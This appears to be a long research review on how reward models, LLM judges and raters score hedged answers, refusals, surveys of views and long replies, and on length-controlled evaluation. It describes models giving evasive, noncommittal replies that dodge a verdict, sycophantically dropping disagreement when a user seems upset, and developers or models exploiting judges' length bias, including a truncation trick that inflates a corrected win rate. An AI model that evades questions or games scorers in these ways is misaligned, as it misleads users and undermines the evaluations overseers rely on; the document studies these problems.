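Current models rarely disguise their refusals of harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 such requests to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The models declined 77% of the time, and 90% of those refusals were explicit. Another 4% of replies gave only part of what the user asked for. Disguised refusals therefore made up at most about 12% of all replies, even if every implicit refusal and partial reply is counted as one. This fits the reward models' preference for open refusals, though developers may also have trained these models to refuse plainly for other reasons.

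### Reward models penalize doubt even when it is justified

An admission of doubt differs from a refusal because the reply can still contain a verdict. Fein and colleagues tested how their five reward models treat such replies, using more than 27,000 questions on math, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared "The answer is", followed by an answer, with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. A reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible replies in this order:

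r(correct) ≥ r(correct, with doubt) ≥ r(wrong, with doubt) ≥ r(wrong)

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt, which violates the last part of this rule. The table shows each model's average over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Doubtful wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly | Doubtful correct answer beats a direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt (points) |
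|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

Adding doubt to a correct answer lowered the rate at which it outscored a wrong one. The average drop was 22.6 percentage points. The effect was especially strong in math, where Skywork-Llama-8B scored a direct wrong answer above a correct one that expressed doubt nearly three-quarters of the time.

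A reward model should prefer direct answers only when it can tell that they are right. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. The main exception was the AllenAI model, which came much closer to the right behavior on PlausibleQA, a set with especially tempting wrong answers. It preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and only 23.5% when it couldn't.

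Model judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested several, including GPT-4o, and all of them marked answers down for phrases expressing certainty or doubt. The penalty for doubt was larger.

### Annotators had only a slight bias against doubt

The penalty is at least as old as the first widely used open reward models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the OpenAssistant model, listed as DeBERTa in the table above, to score differently worded replies to questions about countries' capitals. Plain replies averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86.

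Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful wording would mean that raters prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the replies were only openings such as "I think it's", apparently without the name of a city, and Fein and colleagues found a much weaker penalty in the same model when they scored complete answers.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data behind this reward model, which included WebGPT's comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When only one text in a pair expressed doubt, annotators chose it 9% less often than a plain one. The annotators therefore had a small bias against doubt, which the reward model seems to have exaggerated, much as other reward models exaggerated a slight preference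 for length.

Annotators weren't looking for confident language either. They also chose plain texts slightly more often than texts with phrases such as "I'm certain".

### Does training make models admit doubt less often?

The evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and found that the two without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the one with RLHF expressed certainty more often. These models are very old, and the versions may have differed in ways other than RLHF.

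Preference training doesn't always teach a model to hide uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 sets of questions to test the Tülu 3 models after each stage of training. Many of the questions had no definite answer, for example because nobody knows it or the question omits a necessary detail. On most kinds of question, the models got better at withholding a definite answer when none was available, first after training on example replies and again after DPO on preference pairs. They got worse in the final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct results.

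But the study defines abstention very broadly, counting "I don't know", caveats and long replies that address only parts of the question. A reply that surveys considerations could therefore count as a success, so some of the improvement during preference training may have come from replies that avoided a verdict without admitting doubt.

Kirichenko and colleagues also report that most models rarely abstained on answerable questions, which is evidence against padded non-answers being common. The evidence is weaker for publicly disputed questions, on which models may be more evasive.

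The decline in the last stage is easier to explain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four leading benchmarks and finds that none gives more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. With four options, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Training on the same kind of score teaches a model to guess. But a response that discusses the options without choosing one would also score zero, so this training should discourage padded non-answers too, which can score well only where the scorer doesn't check for an answer.

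### Marked doubt and unmarked non-commitment

These results suggest a distinction between marked doubt and unmarked non-commitment. Marked doubt includes a phrase such as "I'm not sure", which a rater or reward model can recognize and penalize. A reply with unmarked non-commitment omits the verdict without any such phrase. The survey of coal and nuclear power is mostly of this second kind, since it states confidently that burning coal releases pollutants and that nuclear power has had serious accidents.

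If reward models mainly penalize the phrase that expresses doubt, a policy could avoid the penalty by writing a survey instead. This is an inference from experiments that each tested only part of it.

The best support comes from a correction that Fein and colleagues applied to the reward models. They averaged each model's internal activations separately for answers with and without the doubtful phrase, and took the difference as the direction that represents doubt. Removing that direction from the activations reduced the average penalty from 22.6 points to roughly zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The penalty therefore seems to depend largely on a simple feature of the wording that the models can detect.

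Zhou and colleagues found that readers also respond strongly to such phrases. In one experiment, 25 people saw only the beginning of an answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People apparently assume a statement is confident unless its wording suggests otherwise.

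There is also evidence against the inference. The partial replies in Zheng and colleagues' study contained no refusal phrase, yet the reward models often ranked them last, so those models must have detected something else. But reward models did not penalize the vague replies in the vague-rewrite experiment. The survey's last sentence also complicates the inference. "A fair comparison depends on which of these factors you weigh" expresses no doubt about the facts, but a reward model may have learned to treat "depends" as a hedge.

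### A test with four replies

A direct test would compare four replies to the same question: a direct answer, a hedged answer, an open refusal and a survey. The replies should match in length and topic, which is easiest if they share the same list of considerations and differ only in the last sentence. For the coal question, the endings could be these (each has 19 words):

| Reply | Last sentence |
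|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Taking all of these factors into account, coal kills more people than nuclear power for each unit of electricity." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think coal kills more people than nuclear power for each unit of electricity." |
| Open refusal | "I won't take a position on whether coal or nuclear power kills more people for each unit of electricity." |
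| Survey | "Each source has its own risks, and a fair comparison depends on which of these factors you weigh most." |

The questions should be ones people argue about even though the evidence supports a clear answer. With 400 questions, each win rate would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Several reward models and a group of human raters should judge the same replies, because Zheng and colleagues found that the two can disagree.

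If reward models penalize stated doubt but not an answer that avoids committing without saying so, they should score the survey above the hedged answer, even though only the hedged answer gives a verdict. If the survey scores lowest, the models are penalizing the missing verdict and the inference is wrong. Scoring the survey again without its last sentence would show whether they treat "depends" as a hedge.

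The test should also include direct answers with the wrong verdict, since a policy can't always be sure which verdict is right. Let c be the average score for a correct verdict, w the score for a wrong one and s the score for the survey. If c is greater than w, committing to a verdict has the higher expected score when the policy's chance of being right is greater than

(s − w) / (c − w)

This threshold was 77% in the earlier invented example of a closing verdict. If even a wrong verdict scored higher than the survey, guessing would always be the better strategy. The same calculation for hedged answers would show whether admitting doubt makes giving a verdict less risky or only lowers the score.

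A second round could remove the shared list, leaving four one-sentence replies. Comparing the one-sentence direct answer with the full survey would show whether the scorer rewards length and coverage more than a verdict.

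## When is a survey of views the right answer to a disputed question?

A survey of views is the right answer when the facts leave several answers open and the user hasn't said which values should decide between them. A single verdict would then depend on values the model chose for the user. But many disputed questions also have a factual part, and a good survey answers that part before explaining how the rest depends on the user's values.

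### When the facts don't decide

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives a formal argument for sometimes withholding a verdict. The title refers to the CAP theorem in computing. When a network splits, a database spread across it must either refuse some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. Venugopal thinks a language model faces a similar choice when a prompt is semantically underdetermined, meaning that more than one answer is compatible with the available premises. The argument has five steps:

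1. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the premises favor neither.
2. A decisive reply has to pick one of them.
3. A strictly unbiased reply can't pick one, because nothing justifies the preference.
4. A strictly correct reply has to follow from the premises, and neither answer does.
5. The model can make an answer follow by adding a criterion. If the user didn't supply that criterion and nothing else justifies it, it is a bias.

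"Bias" here means any unsupported preference, not only prejudice against a group.

One of Venugopal's examples is whether a company should prioritize profit or employee well-being. The possible answers are profit, well-being and a balanced approach, and a decision rule might score each one like this:

V = β₁ × financial return + β₂ × employee welfare + β₃ × long-term sustainability

The question doesn't specify the three weights. The table uses invented scores out of 10 to show how much the weights matter. In each of the last three columns, one consideration has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

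| Answer | Return, welfare, sustainability | Return matters most | Welfare matters most | Sustainability matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 9, 3, 5 | **7.0** | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Well-being | 4, 9, 6 | 5.4 | **7.4** | 6.2 |
| Balanced approach | 6, 6, 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | **7.2** |

Each answer, including the balanced approach, wins once, so a survey that ends by recommending a balance has taken a side too. Venugopal also warns that a model may have no support for claiming that two options are equally good.

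The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, since a decisive reply must pick an answer, which an unbiased reply can't do. The dispute is over which questions are underdetermined, and that depends on what counts as a premise. Venugopal defines premises as what the prompt contains, but lets the model use outside knowledge to name the capital of France. Outside knowledge also settles whether coal or nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity, so the argument doesn't justify answering that question with a survey of views.

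Outside knowledge could even decide the question about profit. Suppose research showed that putting well-being first also gave the best financial return, raising its score for return from 4 to 10. Well-being would then win in all three columns, with scores of 9.0, 8.6 and 7.4. A survey that left out this evidence would make the choice look more like a matter of values than it is.

Venugopal doesn't recommend surveys for every hard question. When the premises allow only one answer, the model should give it. If they allow more than one, it should ask for the missing criterion, give a conditional answer for each plausible criterion or, if the user needs a decision, recommend one answer and state the assumptions behind it.

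### Covering the range of reasonable views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) also defends surveys. It introduces Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, which in politics is the range of views that the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of one that it may have selected "idiosyncratically or in a biased fashion".

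The choice of answer matters because it can influence users. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* cites experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any attempt to persuade them.

The same study provides good evidence that people on both sides of a value dispute can like a survey of views. It covered 20 disputed policy issues in the United States, including abortion and gun control. The balanced replies had one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. These replies most often won the highest equal approval from both sides, and the two sides' approval differed by less than 5% on average. Participants' approval of them was less than 10% below their approval of replies arguing for their own side.

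A survey can therefore be short and popular. But the participants rated how much they approved of a reply, not whether it helped them decide. The researchers also chose questions about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

A survey can also include too many views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity:

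coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

Coverage and validity are recall and precision applied to opinions. Suppose a question has three reasonable answers, and a reply presents all three plus one that nobody defends. Its coverage is 100% and its validity is 75%. If a reply to the coal question presented "coal is deadlier" and "nuclear is deadlier" as equally reasonable, its coverage would be 100% but its validity only 50%, because the evidence supports just one of them.

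That result depends on who decides which views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* counts those that people "actually support or regard as defensible". Some people believe that nuclear power is deadlier, so a list drawn from their opinions would treat that mistake as a valid view. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the idea with questions that have no single established correct answer, which would exclude the nuclear question, but they admit that defining the window of acceptable views may be difficult.

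Later benchmarks mostly start from people's opinions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval as extracting opinions from crowd discussions and checking which of them a model's reply expresses. OP-Bench has 60 questions and groups users by their opinions. Its judge originally estimated whether a user would feel that a whole reply represented their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the judge's task to checking whether the reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's.

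That change makes sense for replies that present several views, but it also means adding a view can raise the score and should rarely lower it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* similarly criticizes OvertonScore, another coverage measure, because it always improves as a reply adds perspectives, even though longer replies can be harder to read. Training a model on such a score could create the same incentive as a checklist that adds up points.

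Replies can cover many views without being bland. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between OvertonScore and political neutrality, so replies that represented more views tended to be less neutral.

### What a survey can hide

The main objection to surveys is that they can mislead people about the evidence even when every sentence is true. The coal survey has one bullet on nuclear accidents and one on air pollution from coal. A reader could easily conclude that the two dangers are comparable, when coal's death rate is roughly 800 times as high. This is close to the paltering that Liang and colleagues measured.

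Many disputes combine facts and values. Whether a country should replace its coal plants with nuclear ones depends partly on how its citizens weigh safety against cost, and a model has no special authority over that. But it also depends on the death rates from coal and nuclear power, which the model can report without taking a side on the policy. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this. A survey written this way would include definite answers where the evidence supports them.

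A survey can also conceal a judgment that the model gives in another setting. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. They first asked each model to comment on a post by an anonymous user, then sent the same post as if the person talking to the model had written it. In the second setting, GPT-5 took no stance on 23.5% of the opinions it had partly agreed with in the first, and on 17.6% of those it had disagreed with.

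Some of this change may be reasonable. The first prompt asked for an assessment, while the second contained only the post, so the model may have withheld a verdict because nobody asked for one.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a further comparison, where they sent the post alone again but added a background note about the user's recent mood. When the note described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's earlier disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63 percentage points. That figure covers only about 38 posts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed. But the opinions were the same with and without the note, so underdetermination can't explain why GPT-4o stopped disagreeing with them.

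### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Both companies allow balance on disputed values, and neither treats it as a reason to be vague. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In a summary of the section on truth-seeking, OpenAI asks models to be objective by default, have no agenda, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback. OpenAI doesn't claim that its models already meet these aims.

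The examples in the October 2025 version are more specific. In one, a user who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his view. OpenAI (2025) approves a reply with relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but marks "I can't help with that" as a violation. In another, a user asks whether US rules on dangerous pathogens cover the Ebola virus, and the approved reply is "Yes, it's considered a Tier 1 agent."

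Another user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful. The approved paragraph reports that major medical bodies have found it lacks scientific validity, and includes no opposing case. But this user asked for an argument, so the example doesn't show how a model should answer a neutral question.

OpenAI also wants a model to be open about what it withholds. In OpenAI's approved reply to a request for bomb-making instructions, the model first declines to give them, then offers a general outline of engineering processes. The deliberately vague replies that Zheng and colleagues tested contained no statement that anything was being withheld.

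OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes also describe several changes to ChatGPT's style during 2026, intended to put the most important information first and to reduce unnecessary caveats and overly long or bullet-heavy replies. One update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so OpenAI was correcting excess confidence as well as excess caution.

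Anthropic's constitution treats deliberate vagueness as dishonest, but it also says Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions. It rules out false balance and says Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. A survey of views could therefore be a good answer to a question about the ethics of abortion, but not to the coal question.

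Anthropic's 2025 political even-handedness evaluation gives a model matched requests from opposing political sides and compares how well the model engages with each. It separately scores refusals and the acknowledgment of opposing perspectives. The latter includes caveats and qualifications, so hedging can raise that score. Two equally evasive replies could also look even-handed, because the evaluation compares them with each other and not with the evidence.

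### How to recognize an evasive reply

Researchers who study political interviews have worked on a similar problem for decades. Politicians give clear responses to only 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, according to research cited by Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. Their paper describes a system for a competition in which 40 or so teams built software to sort politicians' answers into three classes:

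- **Clear reply:** The answer explicitly provides the requested information.
- **Ambivalent:** The answer allows more than one interpretation because it is implicit, general or partial, or because it dodges or deflects the question.
- **Clear non-reply:** The speaker openly declines, claims not to know or asks for clarification.

The direct answer about coal is a clear reply, the open refusal is a clear non-reply, and the survey of views is an ambivalent reply. Politicians also favor ambivalent replies. Of 3,448 answers from US presidential interviews, 59% were ambivalent and only 10% were clear non-replies.

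Ambivalent answers are hard to identify, and the human annotators often disagreed about them. In *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026), the most common mistake of a system using the language model GLM-4.7 was to label ambivalent answers as clear replies, which it did for 42 of 206. A model judge with the same weakness would credit about one in five ambivalent answers with a verdict they don't contain. Syed and Pedersen found that tentative phrases such as "I believe" could lead their classifier to make the opposite mistake and label a direct answer as ambivalent.

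Kawada had the language model check whether reasonable readers could disagree about what the speaker said, and whether the first sentence after any preamble answers the question. A human reader could also apply both checks.

Chat assistants have their own ways of avoiding a stance. Li and colleagues read the noncommittal replies in their study and found four common patterns:

- **Selective engagement:** The model discusses only the least disputed part of the post.
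- **Rephrasing:** It restates the user's opinion and adds a remark such as "it's a complex issue".
- **Display of concern:** It comforts the user instead of assessing the opinion.
- **Topic-shifting questions:** It asks an open-ended question that leads away from the claim.

The coal survey is mainly an example of selective engagement because it includes only undisputed points and no comparison of the death rates. Its opening remark about a "complex and important topic" resembles the vague comments that often accompany rephrasing.

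Venugopal recommends asking the user a question when a criterion is missing, so asking is not always evasive. A useful check is whether any answer the user might give would change the verdict. Asking if a scholarship should reward grades or financial need passes this check, but asking for the user's opinion of nuclear power fails it because coal has the higher death rate regardless.

### Testing a survey

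These ideas suggest three practical tests for a reply that lacks a single verdict:

- Does it answer the part of the question that the evidence settles?
- Does it identify what the rest depends on, and which answer follows from each choice?
- Could a reader make a different decision after reading it?

Another of Venugopal's examples is almost purely a question of values. The question is whether a scholarship should go to Student A, who has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, or Student B, who has an average of 8.7 and severe need. The prompt includes the relevant facts but doesn't specify how much grades and need should count.

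| Reply | Class | Answers the settled part | Explains what the rest depends on | Could change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal: direct answer | Clear reply | Yes | Nothing left to explain | Yes |
| Coal: open refusal | Clear non-reply | No | No | No |
| Coal: survey | Ambivalent | No | No | Hardly |
| Scholarship: "Both students have strong claims, and there are many factors to weigh." | Ambivalent | No | No | No |
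| Scholarship: "Choose A if grades matter most and B if need does." | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last reply shows why the interview classes aren't enough to identify a padded non-answer. An annotator might call it ambivalent because it doesn't name one winner, but its meaning is unambiguous and a scholarship committee could use it immediately.

No single test is enough. A confident falsehood could easily change a reader's decision, and the coal survey contains settled facts, for example, that burning coal releases pollutants. The first test must apply to the fact the user asked about, here the comparison of death rates.

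A conditional answer can also show how strongly the outcome depends on a value. For the scholarship, Venugopal suggests scoring each student as α × grades + (1 − α) × need, where α is the weight on grades. Suppose the committee divides grades by 10 and scores moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1. Student A then wins only if α is above 0.86, so B should get the scholarship unless grades count for far more than need. If the committee instead scores the stronger candidate on each criterion as 1 and the other as 0, the threshold falls to 0.5. The choice of scale is a value judgment, so a reply that gives a threshold should also state the scale.

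## What does length-controlled evaluation correct, and what does it miss?

Length-controlled evaluation reduces the advantage that long replies get from judges that favor length. It doesn't measure whether a reply answers the question, so a padded non-answer can still score well after the correction. It can also lower the scores of replies that are longer because they contain more useful information.

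### Estimating the result at equal length

The best-known version of length-controlled evaluation began with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives a model and a fixed baseline model the same 805 instructions and compares their replies. For each instruction, a model judge gives the probability that the new model's reply is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

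AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because the people in their data also preferred longer replies. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, the judge's biases could be exploited in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what each model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as the baseline's.

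They fitted a regression with three terms to the judge's preferences:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(M + L + I), where L = φ × tanh(d / s)

- M is the difference in general strength between the two models.
- L is the effect of length. Here d is how much longer the model's reply is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length matters. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before.
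- I allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

They then set L to zero and averaged the probabilities again. The result is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons and its length term is 0.4 (both numbers are invented). A 60% win rate corresponds to log odds of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. Subtracting the length term leaves 0.005, which the sigmoid converts to an expected win rate of 50.1% at equal length. So almost all of the model's lead over the baseline came from the length term.

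### Asking the same model for shorter or longer replies

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by adding an instruction to the prompt. They told models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. A good measure of a model's ability shouldn't change much between the two instructions.

| Win rate (%) | Raw: normal | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Corrected: normal | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed |
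|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points depending only on how much it wrote. Claude 2.1, a much weaker model by this measure, could beat the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo by giving more detail. After correcting for length, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied by about 10 points, and Claude 2.1 could no longer beat the concise version by giving more detail.

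The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but left a 12-point gap between Claude 2.1's concise and detailed replies. That gap could be leftover length bias, or the detailed replies could have been better. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because asking for more detail changes a reply's content as well as its length.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena did not yet correct for length, so its votes included people's preference for longer replies. The closer match suggests that the judge favored length more than people did. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because an increase in correlation that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07).

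Length control moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies were a little over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the public leaderboard. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most. One preference-trained version of Mistral, whose replies were 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues point out that this is what we would expect if the developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

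### When the correction rewards a missing answer

A developer who knows how the correction works can try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting almost all of GPT-4's replies down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length.

The judge gave this damaged set a raw win rate of 3.7%. But because the model lost when its replies were short and won when they matched the baseline's length, the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated that the model would win 25.9% of comparisons at equal length.

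To limit this, Dubois and colleagues penalized large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The corrected win rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. A reply that stops after a few characters is hardly ever an answer, so the correction substantially raised the win rate of a set of replies that were mostly non-answers.

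The penalty could also leave some padding uncorrected. If a model made every reply longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the effects of length and quality, and the penalty would push it towards attributing the wins to quality. Length differences normally vary from one instruction to the next, so this should be a problem only for unusually regular padding.

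Other length corrections make different trade-offs. One averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's reply is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. Cutting replies short raised this score by 40.8 points, because it left very few replies in one of the groups. Another correction divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. Cutting replies short raised that score by only 3.6 points, but the score varied more when models were told to be brief or detailed.

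### Correcting human votes

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena began offering a similar correction for its visitors' votes, called style control. It uses the regression on length and formatting described earlier, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the details. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, measured the difference in each feature relative to the total for both replies:

difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

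Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that their effects would be comparable.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

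If the rescaling gave each difference a standard deviation of one, as seems likely, a coefficient of 0.249 means that one standard deviation of extra length would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%, compared with 52% on the French comparison site. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three-quarters when the regression includes length, which means much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer replies that contain them.

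Some models' ranks changed a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus would have risen only two places if the correction had covered length alone, and eight if it had covered formatting alone.

The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that the ranking without style control became the default for search in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently. That implies the style-controlled ranking was the default elsewhere. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the effects of style in ordinary text conversations were fairly stable between April and July 2025.

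The list of features has also grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that includes emoji and how positive or negative a reply sounds. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes cast partway through a conversation. Voters favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena's *FAQ* says it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because features are easy to add.

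### Is the extra length worth something?

Style control estimates how votes vary with length, but it can't identify the cause. LMSYS acknowledges that an unmeasured quality could make a reply both longer and better. In its example, a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning question will produce a longer reply and may also be more likely to get the answer right.

In the invented example with a 60% win rate, suppose half of the length term of 0.4 came from useful information and half from padding. A fair correction would subtract only 0.2, leaving a win rate of 55%. The standard correction subtracts the full 0.4, leaving a tie at 50%.

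Scale AI's leaderboard gives a reason to suspect that this happens in practice. Its correction covers length, formatting and the time each reply takes to load. Users preferred replies that loaded more slowly. Few people enjoy waiting, so loading time is probably a proxy for something else. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but also allows that the regression may omit some other cause. Length could be a proxy too. Correcting for it moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, and the votes are not enough to determine how much of those drops the models deserved.

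In the French data, correcting for style made the ranking of models agree slightly less with independent tests of ability, although that drop may have been due to chance. The AlpacaEval correction improved agreement with human votes. Both results can be true because a model judge may overvalue length while people value it partly for good reasons. They suggest that correcting model judges' ratings is safer than correcting people's.

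### Desirability and information

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the useful and useless effects of length on a GPT-4 judge. They divide the judged quality of a reply into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the reply. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, which normally rises with length. Hu and colleagues estimated it using conditional entropy, a measure of how much information the reply contains given the prompt.

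They tested the two parts separately by having GPT-4 write replies in different styles and compete against its own ordinary replies. In the first test, the amount of information stayed about the same. Replies that were biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic lost far more than half of their comparisons. So did replies that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details, so the judge could detect at least crude padding. In the second test, they asked for concise or detailed replies without trying to change their desirability. Detailed replies won most often and concise replies least often.

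A prompt that aimed to improve both parts raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary replies from 50% to 70%. It asked for a richly detailed reply that explored all dimensions of the topic, with every part relevant and logical. It never asked for a conclusion, so a survey of coal and nuclear power that reached none would satisfy most of it.

A reply without a verdict can do well on both parts. The coal survey is consistent, polite and almost entirely true, and its five bullet points contain a fair amount of information. A judge that found it evasive could reject it, which would lower its desirability. But none of the styles Hu and colleagues tested was evasive, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 would reject such a reply.

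### Matching lengths can still compare two non-answers

Hu and colleagues also proposed a different correction, AdapAlpaca, which compares each reply with a reference reply in the same length range instead of adjusting the win rate afterwards. They used it to examine the Tülu 2 models and found that DPO training improved their win rates, but by less than under the original AlpacaEval, where some of the apparent improvement was due to length.

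Their illustration of why matching helps also shows, unintentionally, what matching misses. The prompt contains a tweet calling a woman an idiot and asks the model to decide whether it is offensive. The tested reply, about 600 words long, opens by listing what such a decision requires and closes by saying that "to definitively classify a tweet as offensive requires contextual insight and understanding."

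AlpacaEval's reference reply was much shorter than the tested reply and began with a caveat that the answer can be subjective and depends on various factors. GPT-4 chose the tested reply, while the human chose the reference. When AdapAlpaca supplied a reference about as long as the tested reply, GPT-4 and the human agreed, which Hu and colleagues count as a success.

The passages they print from these three replies contain no verdict on whether the tweet is offensive. The omitted middle of each reply could contain one, but the openings and endings look very much like padded non-answers. Matching the lengths made the judge agree with the human, but both were then choosing between two replies that apparently avoided the question.

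The regression method has the same limitation. Suppose two models each write 120 words about coal and nuclear power, using the same five bullet points. One ends by naming coal as far deadlier and the other ends with "it depends". Their replies differ from the baseline's in length by the same amount, so with the same φ they get the same length term, say 0.4. What happens next depends entirely on the judge:

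| How the judge treats the verdict | Raw win rate: verdict / no verdict | Corrected win rate: verdict / no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it | 65% / 60% | 55% / 50% |
| Ignores it | 60% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Dislikes it | 55% / 60% | 45% / 50% |

The correction lowers both scores and leaves their order unchanged, so any preference the judge already has for verdicts or for evasion remains. Length control can still make padded non-answers less attractive when they win because they are long, but not when they win because they are safe, broad or hard to fault.

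### How long should the reply have been?

A length-controlled win rate compares a model with a baseline whose own replies may be too long. Some researchers have instead tried to determine how long a reply should be.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no correct length. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each prompt, set to the length of the shortest reply from three strong models. Any reply that exceeds the limit automatically loses. On a modified AlpacaEval, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 46% and 49% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B also had the highest win rate of the standard models tested.

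A word limit removes the reward for exceeding it and leaves no length coefficient to estimate or exploit. It may also force a model to prioritize the most important content. But an evasive reply can fit within any limit, and the judge still has to choose between replies that comply.

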